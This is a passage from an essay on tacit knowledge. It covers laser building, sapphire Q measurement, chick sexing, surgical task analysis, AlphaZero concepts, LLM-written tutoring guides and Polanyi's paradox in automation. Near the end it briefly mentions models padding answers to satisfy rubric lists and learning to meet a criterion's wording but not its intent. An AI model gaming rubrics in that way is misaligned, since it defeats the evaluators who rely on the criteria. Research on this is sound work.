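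In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Much had already been written about the laser, but nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a scientist who moved between them. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

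Some of these failures occurred because physicists kept back things they could have said, which makes the failures weak evidence about the limits of writing. The early articles were mainly claims to priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article never contains enough "to enable anyone else to do it". British universities saw one another as competitors, and although they let visitors look round and answered their questions, some volunteered nothing.

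Even the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which features mattered. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that machinists had to follow them very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The struggling laboratory had plenty of explicit information but didn't know that the shape could be inexact, which someone could have told it in one sentence.

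### Whether anyone knew about the lead

Collins retold the study in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example in later accounts is the top lead, the wire joining a large capacitor to the laser's upper electrode, which early builders kept short without knowing why. He explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the circuit diagram misled physicists who had nothing else to work from. They naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Physicists who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do.

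Thornton doubts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that this was knowledge, but Collins suggests an answer in his reply to Henry and Lowney. He says that if he can ride a bike, he knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. He thinks philosophers find this puzzling only because they start from a definition of knowledge that suits explicit knowledge. By his standard, the physicists who copied the frame knew how to build a working laser, even though nobody knew that the lead had to be short.

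That seems right, but it means that the physicists who wrote "keep the top lead short" had discovered a new fact about the laser, rather than putting into words something the early builders had known all along. Questioning the builders more patiently would not have uncovered this fact, because none of them knew that the lead's length mattered.

Other parts of the technique became explicit in more ordinary ways. By the time Collins published, a journal of scientific instruments had carried an unusually detailed article on building one type of TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory was trying to follow it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins didn't yet know whether this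 attempt would succeed. Two Canadian firms had also started manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

Secrecy can't explain every difficulty in building a laser. Thornton mentions a scientist in the 1985 account who already had one working laser but ran into surprising trouble when he tried to make a second.

### How long sapphire rings

In Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the technique is a measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal describes how slowly its vibrations die away after someone sets it ringing. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves in a time

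t = Q × ln 2 / (πf)

The samples in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. With a Q of 400 million, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve, and with a Q of 50 million it takes less than 5 minutes. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors because such mirrors add less noise to the signal.

A team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had been reporting Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. To measure Q, experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and record how fast the vibration fades. Any energy that escapes through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so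 a low reading can result from either a poor crystal or a poor measurement. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. Others suspected that the Russians had special crystals developed for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clarify the matter.

Collins interviewed and observed the Glasgow group in the summer of 1999, as part of longer fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists. Members of the group had spent a week in Moscow the year before, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov had then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried twenty ways of hanging it over three weeks, but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had seen how carefully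 he worked. In June 1999 he came back with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American sapphire. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on, each of which goes unsaid for a different reason. The first four match reasons that he later gave for relational knowledge going unsaid:

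- *Concealed knowledge*: besides secrets, this includes details that a journal has no space for. Reports rarely mention the vacuum used in trial runs, for example. Checkhov spent half as long pumping out the air as the Glasgow group did, which left time for more trials, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.
- *Mismatched salience*: two experimenters concentrate on different variables. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on wires about as long as a full-size detector would need. Checkhov used very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
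- *Ostensive knowledge*: someone has to show it or let the visitor feel it. The thread needs a little grease, but too much or too little lowers the result, and a Glasgow physicist could say only that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".
- *Unrecognised knowledge*: the visitor picks up a habit that neither side knows is important. Collins thinks the choice of thread and the way of clamping it were partly like this.
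- *Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge*: people do things such as forming acceptable sentences without knowing how, and learners pick this up by unconscious imitation. Collins doesn't think the visits passed on any of this, because both groups already shared the same broad language of science.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, a working paper by Collins (2000), headed the fifth kind "uncognizable". The article published a year later adds "uncognized" to the heading and leaves open whether scientists will ever explain such abilities. This kind has no counterpart among the reasons he gave in 2010 for relational knowledge.

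Some of what the visits conveyed was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written, in a book published in English in 1985, that a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic. After watching Checkhov, the Glasgow group replaced their commercial laboratory grease with lard, or ran the thread behind an ear to pick up grease from the skin. Some people's skin grease worked better than others', so the group began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

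The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing they had learned. In the past, they would have accepted a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same figure. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed it. Collins suggests that scientists could report in writing how much patience a measurement takes, for example by stating that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven. Readers would then at least know not to give up after a week.

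Collins watched the work and asked about it, so he was able to put much of the technique into words in his article. He doesn't specify how much grease to use or how far to polish a tungsten wire, which can replace the silk. Collins says there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, but he mentions no attempt to weigh the thread before and after greasing it, so these details may simply not have been measured.

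The story is also an imperfect test of tacit knowledge. The Glasgow group failed for three weeks with a crystal that turned out to be poor, then succeeded with a different crystal and another week of Checkhov's help. Collins attributes only some of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge. An Australian group also briefly reported matching the Russian result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire. If it did, a visit from Checkhov was useful but not essential.

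### The baker and the bread machine

In Nonaka and Takeuchi's bread machine story, a team is supposed to have succeeded in making a craftsman's skill explicit and building it into a product. *La máquina de hacer pan* (Mondaca, 2023) retells the story. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread maker, but the early models made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, suggested learning from the head baker of an Osaka hotel, who was famous for his bread. While working with him, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. She described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and after a year of trial and error they had a machine that reproduced the movement.

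Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this account by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing the actions. They found that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions, all mechanical. It still works because people do the rest. The owner has to buy suitable flour, notice if the yeast is too old and decide whether the loaf is good enough to serve. They call the machine a "social prosthesis", which is useful because people have rearranged the world around it. They argue that nobody made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit.

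Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that the twist solved the problem. Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes describe the problem as the taste of the bread and sometimes as the kneading. Gourlay argues that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on the kneading, so if the problem was taste, the team may have solved it by accident while changing other things. If the problem was the kneading, Tanaka's observation may well have mattered. Either way, Gourlay thinks the engineers replaced the baker's task with a different one that suited a machine.

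The knowledge that became explicit was therefore quite narrow. An apprentice noticed one movement and named it, and engineers turned it into a specification. The name was only a rough description, since they needed a year of experiments to get from it to a working machine. The baker's judgement of when dough is ready, or of how much one loaf may differ from the next, remained tacit. This doesn't show that nobody could have put it into words, because Matsushita had little reason to keep asking once the machine made bread that people would buy.

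### Weapons knowledge that disappeared

The laser builders and the Glasgow group were trying to acquire a technique. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether a society can lose one it already has. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* draws on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. Its definition of tacit knowledge, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), covers everything from the weak claim to the strong one.

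They summarised part of their case in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thought at first that the hard part would be producing the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

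MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that much of this skill exists in people rather than in documents. If a country stopped designing weapons for so long that no new generation learned from the old one, the documents would survive, but anyone starting again would have to partly reinvent the technology. In that limited sense, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". The argument relies only on the middle claim, because it concerns what successors could do with the records their predecessors happened to leave. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) makes the related point that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

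The United States later lost some of this knowledge unintentionally. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it around the end of the 1980s, and about a decade later the government needed more to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Difficulties in making Fogbank again delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost an extra $69 million.

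Part of this was a failure to write things down while the people who knew them could still be asked. But the new staff also had trouble when they followed the old process as far as they could reconstruct it. According to an account of the recovery that Los Alamos published in 2009, the staff compared historical records with their own results and found that their improvement to one step had removed something the finished material depended on, which the original workers hadn't known mattered.

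The retired workers probably could not have revealed this in interviews, just as the first laser builders could not have revealed that the lead mattered. An unbroken line of apprentices might have preserved the step by copying it, but explaining it took research. The staff who recovered the process therefore understood at least this part of it better than its inventors had. The details remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much still depends on experienced workers.

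### What a failed transfer can prove

Field studies can show that a transfer failed in practice. In 1971, able physicists with money and equipment could not build a TEA laser from the literature available to them. This is good evidence for the middle claim about that laser, those readers and those documents, but it doesn't show that the physicists were bound to fail. Collins suggested in 1974 that some of the tacit rules involved in all knowledge "may be impossible to formulate in principle", but he based his argument on Wittgenstein, not on the lasers. He was more careful about the lasers, writing that nobody could categorically rule out a laboratory ever succeeding from published sources, because someone might even reinvent the device without reading anything.

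A visit also provides several things at once, so an observer can't tell which of them was necessary. The Glasgow group got spoken advice, demonstrations, a supply of Chinese silk thread and the confidence to continue. Separating these would require an experiment that gave some laboratories a very detailed manual, let others telephone as well, and let a third group visit, but Collins could only study the cases he found. He also acknowledged that the TEA laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that physicists had not yet learned the relevant skills in their training.

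When a difficult technique becomes easy, that doesn't show that anyone has written down the skill it required. In the sapphire article, Collins describes four ways a technique can become easier. People who work together notice and mention what they had left out, or scientists come to understand why a step matters and can then write it down. A skill can also spread through personal contact until most people in a field have it, or a manufacturer can sell a device that makes it unnecessary. The last two can happen without anyone putting the original skill into words.

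Collins also argues that as long as science keeps developing, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and experimenters will pass on some of the necessary skills only tacitly. If he is right, laboratories will always contain some tacit knowledge, even if each piece of it eventually becomes explicit.

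## Experiments on getting experts' knowledge into words

An experiment can isolate what words contribute, which the visits between Moscow and Glasgow could not do. Researchers get experts to explain their skill, give the explanation to people who lack it, and measure how much they improve. Since the 1980s, the methods for getting these explanations have expanded from a psychologist's own analysis and structured interviews to include language models.

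### One page on sexing chicks

Expert chick sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide a chick's sex, as Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing*. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, nevertheless put much of the visual part of the skill on one page.

The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals, without working out how to tell the males from the females. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson circled the part of each picture that mattered, a bead about the size of a pinhead. Once the researchers knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed with it.

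Carlson articulated his knowledge by pointing, and the researchers codified it. Their instruction sheet explained how to find the bead, compared the male shape to a ball or watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree, and included a few sketches. Novices took about a minute to read it. They classified 60.5% of the pictures correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards, where guessing would give about 50%. Five professional sexers, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72% on the same pictures. Other novices who saw the pictures twice without any instruction did slightly worse the second time.

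The instructed novices also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after. The sheet therefore seems to have captured something close to what the professionals see, rather than just a different rule that happens to work.

But a minute's reading didn't make the novices better sexers than the professionals, who are over 98% accurate at work. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types of chick, and a sexer can't press on the bead in a photograph to see how its shape changes. Biederman and Shiffrar estimate that on a normal mix of types, the professionals would have scored 84% from pictures and the instructed novices 90%. They think it highly unlikely that their novices could match the professionals at sexing live birds, which also takes skilled hands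 (what Collins calls somatic knowledge).

The last few percentage points of accuracy matter in this job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97% would have owed the hatchery money. The professionals said they had reached 95% in two or three months, and then spent years learning the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled pictures could shorten those years, since none of the sexers remembered seeing simple diagrams in training, but they didn't test this.

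So a large part of the visual skill of chick sexing had simply not been put into words, even though experts had found it hard to explain for decades. The researchers could also settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open, because a chick is male or female whatever sexers think. Nobody has a similar way to settle whether a report is well edited.

### What surgeons leave out

Carlson knew which part of the picture mattered, but experts who describe a longer procedure often skip whole steps. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for recovering the steps and decisions behind a skilled performance. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, used it with three surgeons who were teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers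 filmed each surgeon teaching a junior doctor and asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then reviewed the films and questioned the surgeons about what they had been thinking and deciding.

The interviews produced a checklist of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They had described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

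Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to skills becoming automatic with practice, so that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. That seems too strong, because the same surgeons supplied the missing material when asked the right questions. Some omissions may not reflect any difficulty in putting a step into words. The checklist includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which any surgeon could describe but might not bother to mention to a colleague who is watching.

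*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study from the same university, examined how three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. Three other surgeons, who weren't being tested, helped to establish a full list of 46 steps. When the experts described the operation unprompted in an interview, they covered an average of 44% of the steps, and with prompting they reached 66%.

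A typical expert's account therefore still lacked a third of the steps after a skilled interview, although other surgeons had supplied them. This is a good reason to interview several people. But a step gets onto the list only if some surgeon has managed to state it, so the percentages leave out anything that no surgeon can state. An item on the list may also name a piece of knowledge without conveying it. For example, one of the colonoscopy decisions is how far the surgeon can push without causing harm, but the published list doesn't explain how to recognise that point.

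The recovered material seems to help learners. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in surgery in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis improved learning. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* describes similar results for hip replacement, where trainees worked faster, made fewer errors and placed the artificial socket more accurately. The main drawback is that capturing one hour of expertise takes a trained analyst roughly 30 to 35 hours.

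A language model could do some of the interviewing more cheaply. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that questions employees about a table of data until it can describe every column. It recovered all the facts in 94.9% of 864 simulations. But language models also played the employees, and each could state the facts it had when asked. The simulations therefore tested whether an agent can find the right colleague, which is a relational problem, but not whether it can help an expert who struggles to put their knowledge into words.

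### Chess concepts without descriptions

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player but can't answer an interviewer's questions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess knowledge directly from its network and teach it to people.

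AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded the activity inside the network, which is a long list of numbers, at each step of the continuation it chose and of worse ones it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity on the chosen continuation and z⁻ the activity on a rejected one. The weights pick out something that the better plan has at least as much of as the worse one. Schut and colleagues chose the solution with the smallest total weight, so that most of the weights would be zero, and treated it as a candidate concept.

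Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if it could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained the weaker version on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games clearly enough.

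Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

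Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. With so few players, chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the results.

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept, and the method doesn't produce one. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some concepts, but they warn that their explanations may not capture the concepts' full depth. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The weakness later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, but it is much harder to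 say what the puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept.

Existing chess vocabulary may be a poor fit for such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. Models can now also justify their moves in English, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, though a convincing justification may not describe what led to the move.

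### A tutoring guide written by a language model

A language model can study examples of expert work, as Schut and colleagues' grandmasters did, and then write down what it finds. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use what a model wrote about how maths tutors respond when a child makes a mistake.

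Cho and colleagues used an existing collection of real online tutoring conversations with children in the first five years of school. In one conversation, a child is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3, and answers 10. The original tutor, a novice, called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. An expert who read the conversation later suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats. The researchers gave 320 such conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process.

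GPT-4o produced an eight-step guide in which the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the child's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks that the child has understood and ends with praise. Cho and colleagues compared it with a guide that other researchers had developed by using cognitive task analysis in interviews with four expert tutors. In that guide, the tutor follows three steps, which are to work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a menu of options, such as "Provide a hint" or "Simplify the question".

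The main experiment had five conditions. Some novices got no guide, some got the guide from the expert interviews, and the rest got one of three guides by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote one without seeing any conversations, one from the conversations with a limit of three steps, and one from the conversations with no limit. After exclusions, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring took part. Each read three worked examples and then wrote replies to five new mistakes.

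GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Cho and colleagues defined the *expert–novice gap* as the expert's average score on a conversation minus the novice's:

| Guide the novices received | Expert–novice gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
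| By GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, no limit | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

With the last guide, the gap was 0.517 points smaller than with the guide from the interviews, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. (The intervals overlap, but much of the uncertainty is common to both conditions and cancels out in the comparison.)

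These results don't show that the novices had become as good as the experts. The estimate of −0.088 is close to zero, but the data are also reasonably compatible with the upper end of the interval, where novices would still be about 0.6 points behind, more than two thirds of the gap without any guide. The intervals for the other three guides also include zero, even though the best estimates leave about half of the original gap. To establish equality, Cho and colleagues would have had to choose a difference small enough to ignore, then show that the whole interval fell within that margin. They acknowledge that their intervals don't establish equivalence.

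### How much of the gain was tacit knowledge?

Cho and colleagues interpret the result as support for Polanyi, because the experts knew more than they could tell their interviewers and a language model recovered some of that knowledge from their behaviour. But most of the improvement was in caring, where the gap was 0.818 points smaller than with the interview-based guide. Usefulness did not differ significantly.

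The probable reason is that the GPT-4o guide gives encouragement more prominence. Its second step is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies that novices wrote with it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the guide from the interviews, encouraging the student is one option in a long menu. The expert tutors could almost certainly have said that children need encouragement, since the interview guide mentions it, but they or their interviewers failed to convey how prominent it should be. This is like the editor who can list her criteria but can't say how much weight each should have.

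In a further test that supports this reading, GPT-4o itself wrote replies using various guides, including general advice on correcting students published by two universities. Overall, replies written with this advice did not score significantly worse than those written with the guide from the tutoring conversations, and one version of the advice led to higher scores on caring. But the guide from the conversations led to clearly higher scores on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So GPT-4o seems to have learned something specific to maths tutoring from the conversations, even if that isn't what helped the novices most.

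The comparison may also have been unfair to the experts. Other researchers turned their interviews into a framework of categories, which isn't the same as asking four tutors to write the best possible advice for a beginner. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned into three steps, its guide did no better than the experts'. The guide it wrote without conversations had nine steps and also did no better, so length alone wasn't enough. All the novices in each condition saw the same version of the guide, so some of the difference could come from its wording.

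Another problem is that GPT-4o both wrote the winning guide and judged the replies. When Cho and colleagues checked the results with Grok, a model from another company, the pattern was similar. They also had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies without knowing which condition each came from. The tutors' ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The scores are therefore less reliable for usefulness, which probably matters more for learning maths, and the researchers did not measure whether any child learned more.

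The scale may also miss part of what experts do well. GPT-4o's replies, written without a guide, scored only about 0.04 points lower than the experts' replies on a version of the scale that also rated how human they sounded. Either GPT-4o was already about as good as expert tutors at writing a single reply, or the scoring didn't detect the difference.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. A guide that a language model wrote from expert behaviour helped novices more, on these scores, than one particular guide based on interviews. This is evidence that what experts say in an interview isn't the limit of what anyone can articulate. The study also shows why the middle claim should specify a date. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first part of the study with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, its guides didn't improve its replies, but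 the main findings held for two Claude models from late 2025.

Explanations don't always help novices this much. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from language models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result may no longer hold, because those models are now well over a year old and current ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

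### Criteria that change during grading

All these experiments assume that the expert's knowledge stays the same while someone tries to put it into words, which may be wrong for standards of good work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models write criteria for judging a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

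The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks. As they graded more outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted old ones, and some changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them said this had revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

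Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging" of the outputs. Their study can't establish anything so general, because its nine participants spent at most 40 minutes on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. A senior editor who has read thousands of reports might change her criteria much less. But even she may never have thought about whether an agent's summary should mention the agent's doubts until she reads one that does.

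Later work mostly assumes that criteria will change and tries to keep up with them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the criteria come from comparing pairs of outputs while a model trains, and the list grows as new weaknesses appear. One added criterion was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which nobody would think to write before a model had started padding its answers to satisfy the existing list. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' comments on particular passages. Its procedure narrows a criterion that keeps matching comments about something else, and adds a new one only when repairing the old ones won't cover a recurring concern. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that a criterion's meaning can also shift during training while its wording stays the same, for example because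 the model learns to satisfy the wording but not the intent, but the survey's proposed measure of this shift still needs testing.

This evidence doesn't show whether people whose criteria change are discovering a standard they already had or forming one as they go. If they already had it, the new criterion was unarticulated knowledge, and the outputs prompted them to state it. If they were forming it, even the best interviewer could not have drawn it out beforehand, because it didn't yet fully exist. One test would be to show two groups of experts the same outputs in different orders. If both groups ended up with much the same criteria, they probably shared a standard from the start. If the criteria depended on the order, the grading must have helped to create them.

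## Machines that perform tasks nobody could describe

Engineers have also needed experts to put their knowledge into words, so that it could be programmed into a machine. Before machine learning became the dominant approach, a computer could do only what somebody had spelled out step by step, so any skill that people couldn't describe seemed impossible to automate. Computers now have many such skills, although people still can't describe most of them.

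### Rules taken from experts

*Expert systems* were programs that applied if-then rules to reach the conclusions an expert would. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, had several hundred rules. Under a typical rule, if a bacterium had a certain shape, reacted to a stain in a certain way and came from a patient with weak defences, there was some evidence that it belonged to a particular species. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients without knowing who or what had chosen them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

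Interviews could yield enough rules for a narrow field, but getting them out of experts was slow, and programmers came to call this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, adds that the rules soon went out of date unless somebody revised them. Programmers were also describing a group's practices from outside, and their programs couldn't recognise when a member of the group would be right to break a rule.

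Chess computers, by contrast, came to beat grandmasters by following instructions that people wrote without first having to extract the grandmasters' intuition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters take in the board as a whole in a way that nobody could fully explain. A computer that tried to calculate every possible game to the end would have to be many times bigger than the universe. But as Collins recalls, programs only had to look a little further ahead than earlier ones had and estimate the strength of the positions they reached.

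Kurt Fenstermacher pointed out in a 2005 abstract that even when people can't explain what they know, someone may still be able to represent it formally. Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* reproduces the abstract.

### Polanyi's own example

Polanyi used face recognition as his example of knowing more than we can tell. Programmers could write rules about the distance between the eyes or the width of the nose, but these measurements change when the head turns or the light moves. Machines became good at recognising faces once engineers gave them examples instead of rules.

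FaceNet, a system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin described at Google in 2015, shows how this works. A neural network turns each photograph into 128 numbers, which fix a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Training uses three photographs at a time: a and p show the same person, and n shows somebody else. The aim is that

d(a, p) + 0.2 < d(a, n)

where d is the squared distance between two points. If the condition fails, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to bring a and p closer together and move n away. After training on many millions of photographs, the network could tell whether two pictures in a standard test showed the same person with 99.63% accuracy. People had scored about 97.5% on closely cropped versions of the pictures.

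Nobody specified which features of a face the network should use. The people who labelled the photographs only had to know who was in them. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati noted in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that this approach succeeded only after the internet had made labelled examples plentiful.

Face recognition software therefore refutes the idea that no program can perform a task people know how to do only tacitly. Polanyi's observation still holds, because people are no better than before at explaining how they recognise a friend.

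### Polanyi's paradox in economics

The economist David Autor introduced the name "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment. Programmers could automate a task only if somebody could state the procedure, and nobody could do this for many tasks that people find easy. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced so many clerical and production workers, whose tasks followed rules, but not managers or cleaners. Jobs had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrunk in the middle.

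Autor saw two ways round the paradox, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarised. One was machine learning. The other was *environmental control*, which means arranging a machine's surroundings so that it needs less flexibility.

Ten years later, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) described the paradox as a constraint on "traditional computers" and called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". Autor thought AI had the opposite weakness, because it couldn't be trusted with facts and numbers. That description of its weakness is less accurate now, since models write mathematical proofs that pass line-by-line checks by computer.

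It can be hard to tell which of Autor's two routes has worked, and driving is an example. Lowney recalls that Dreyfus and Collins both held that computers would never drive cars. Dreyfus argued that nobody could set out a driver's skill as explicit instructions, and Collins argued that driving depends on collective tacit knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. They are strong evidence against Dreyfus's argument, because they learned much of the skill from examples. They are weaker evidence against Collins's, because the companies choose where the cars operate and often map the streets in detail beforehand, which is a form of environmental control. A better test would be to move a car from Phoenix to Delhi and see whether it adapted as a human driver does.

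### Hard to instruct, hard to inspect

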